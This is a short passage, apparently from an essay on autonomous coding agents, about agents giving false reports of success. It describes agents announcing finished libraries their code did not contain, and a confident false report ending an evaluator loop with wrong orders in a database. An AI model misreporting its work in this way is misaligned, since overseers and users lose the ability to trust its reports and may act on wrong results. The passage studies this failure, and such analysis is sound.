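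These reports may be honest mistakes. The agents in *Building to the Test* also announced finished libraries that their code didn't contain, apparently without noticing. But a false report affects a loop the same way whether the agent is lying or mistaken. If the supplier task had run under the Ralph plugin or Claude Code's goal evaluator, a confident report of success could have ended the loop with the wrong orders in the database.
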